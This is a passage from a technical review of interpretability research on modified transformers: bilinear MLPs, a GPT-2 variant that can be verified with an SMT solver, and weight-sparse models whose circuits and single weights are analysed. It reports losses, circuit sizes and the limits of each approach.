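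For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a 6-layer model on short children's stories and used sparse autoencoders to find features at the input and output of an MLP. One output feature is active after negations such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and works much like the two-dimensional example, with features for negation and for negative words as the two inputs. They say that they picked this case by hand. When the feature is active, values computed from the two eigenvectors alone correlate with its activation at 0.66, so they explain a little under half of the variance.

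Across three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most output features. This result depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. The output directions come from activations, so in deep models the analysis isn't purely weight-based.

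The table gives the loss of 6-layer models with three kinds of gated MLP. ReGLU uses a ReLU where SwiGLU, Llama's version, uses Swish.

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needs 6% less data for the same loss, but each training step takes longer, so for the same training time the difference disappears.

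Fine-tuning can also convert an existing model. Swish is $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ with $\beta=1$, and at $\beta=0$ it becomes $x/2$, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, lowering $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens and then training on 280 million more. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control fine-tuned the same way with $\beta$ unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking.

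### A transformer that a solver can check

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) chose operations to suit an SMT solver, a program that either finds an input that violates a stated property or proves that none exists. These solvers work well on linear formulas and finite sets of cases, but poorly on products of two variables.

Somani therefore trained versions of GPT-2 small with LeakyReLU in place of GeLU and sparsemax in place of softmax. Both functions are piecewise linear. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant. Sparsemax returns the non-negative weights that add up to one and are closest to the scores. For scores of 0.5 and 0 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and for scores of 2 and 0 they are exactly 1 and 0. Finally, Somani replaced all 25 normalizations with fixed affine maps during 5,000 further training steps and folded the maps into the weights.

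| Model | Loss on OpenWebText | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 small, trained the same way | 3.1340 | |
| With sparsemax | 3.1973 | +0.0633 |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | −0.0004 |
| Also without normalization | 3.2056 | +0.0087 |

Most of the total degradation of 0.072 comes from sparsemax. The 0.0087 for the last step may be too low because it was measured against the model before the extra training. Baroni and colleagues measured 0.067 for GPT-2 small against a control with the same extra training.

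Attention is still not linear after these changes, because a head multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. With 768 dimensions, these products made encoding the original heads intractable. Somani replaced selected heads with short programs that compute the attention pattern from only the tokens' identities and positions. For a given prompt, the pattern is then constant, so the head is linear.

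The proofs concern one small circuit, which chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. It runs from the embedding through the first MLP and one program head to the logits. On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani verified that

- the circuit always gives the correct quotation mark,
- the answer doesn't depend on irrelevant content in the prompt,
- deleting any of the three connections changes the answer on at least one prompt (in fact on 640), and
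- the answer stays the same if every entry of the final residual stream shifts by up to 0.01.

Running the circuit on every prompt would be enough to establish the first property. The last one covers infinitely many states, and it has a simple exact form because no normalization follows. Let $m$ be the margin between the logits of the correct and the wrong mark, and $u_y-u_t$ the difference between their unembedding vectors. The answer is safe for shifts of up to

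$$\frac{m}{\|u_y-u_t\|_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of the entries. With a margin of 0.1 and a difference of (1, −2, 1), this is 0.1/4 = 0.025. The smallest value over the 1,280 prompts was 0.015.

The proof doesn't establish how the full model closes quotes. When Somani removed the two heads originally selected for the task, the model still gave the right answer on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so other components can also close quotes. The solver also found an input outside the list on which the circuit gives the wrong answer. For the nearly identical task of matching brackets, small circuits kept failing on a few new prompts, and the only exact circuit included all 144 heads.

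### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) keep the transformer's nonlinear operations but make nearly all of its weights zero. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

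This makes most virtual weights exactly zero. If two neurons each use 4 of the 2,048 entries of the residual stream at random, they share an entry in less than 1% of cases. Individual entries of the stream can also have a meaning in these models, because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero. The models use RMSNorm because folding LayerNorm's centering into the weights would also remove zeros, for example by turning the row (3, 0, 0) into (2, −1, −1).

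The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, and searched for the smallest part of the model that performs each one when everything else is fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from similarly good dense models, which have few zero weights. In the quotation circuit, the first MLP writes one number that is positive for any opening quotation mark and another whose sign depends on the type of mark. A later head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies that mark's type.

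Gao and colleagues found that replacing the activations outside a circuit with their averages preserved performance on the task, while replacing only those inside it severely damaged performance. Their best test was a prediction about the circuit that counts nested brackets. One head in this circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

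The search for these circuits used prompts for each task. The parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which the circuit uses, so one might find this circuit from the weights alone. Gao and colleagues doubt this would work for bracket counting, where the parts have hundreds of connections.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but argues that the circuits don't reflect what the sparse model computes. Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of this, reporting that in early experiments their circuits had much more trouble passing a stricter test that replaces the supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts.

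The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built for full matrices. In the online post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls this "a terrible cost" for the certainty that no interference weights exist.

### Explaining single weights

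In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, without choosing a task. They set an MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions that pick out those positions. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from".

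A function's score is the share of lost performance that comes back when the weight is restored only at the positions the function picks. Restoring the weight only at the other positions should bring back almost nothing. A weight passes if the function's positions recover at least 75% of the lost performance and the other positions recover at most 25%. A function that picks more than half of all positions doesn't count.

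| Model | Same text | New text | Robust over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights. Drori's two models are the fairest to compare because they have the same architecture and training text. Nearly all the apparent successes in dense models disappear on new text, which shows how easily a plausible description can fit by chance. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

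Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights lack a reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard the share they could describe as a lower bound, because their functions use only nearby tokens and can't express, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes.

### Do the findings apply to ordinary models?

All these results are about altered models, and retraining can change a mechanism while leaving its weights in place, as happened with the confidence neurons in GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

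Pearce and colleagues propose replacing ordinary MLPs with bilinear ones, so that researchers would analyze the model people actually use. This is reasonable where the change barely affects performance, as with a small bilinear model given the same training time. But *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use gated MLPs, and that a bilinear model must be trained from scratch. The TinyLlama experiment suggests that converting an existing model may take less training. However, Pearce and colleagues report only the converted model's loss, so it is unknown whether its eigenvectors describe the original TinyLlama.

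Somani makes no claims about the unmodified model and describes the approach as building the object one can verify. Somani notes that the verified circuit has the same outline as the quotation circuit of Gao and colleagues. This resemblance is weak evidence, because an early MLP followed by one head is about the simplest design that could do the task, and the full model barely depends on that head.

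Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, but they hope that both kinds learn similar circuits. As early evidence, they report that the same tokens tend to be hard to predict for both, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points. The bracket mistake that carried over to dense models is more specific evidence because it followed from one particular mechanism.

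Their most direct reply is to train a sparse model together with an existing dense one. Maps called bridges translate activations between the two models before every attention layer and MLP, and training rewards combinations of sparse and dense layers that reproduce the dense model's output. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, the researchers changed the sparse model's activation that encodes the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. The same procedure had a weaker effect in a second task, which requires a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True".

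Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that the dense model uses a direction corresponding to the sparse model's number. To show that the circuits match, one would also have to change the key that the sparse head uses to find the opening mark and check that the dense model's attention moves in the same way.
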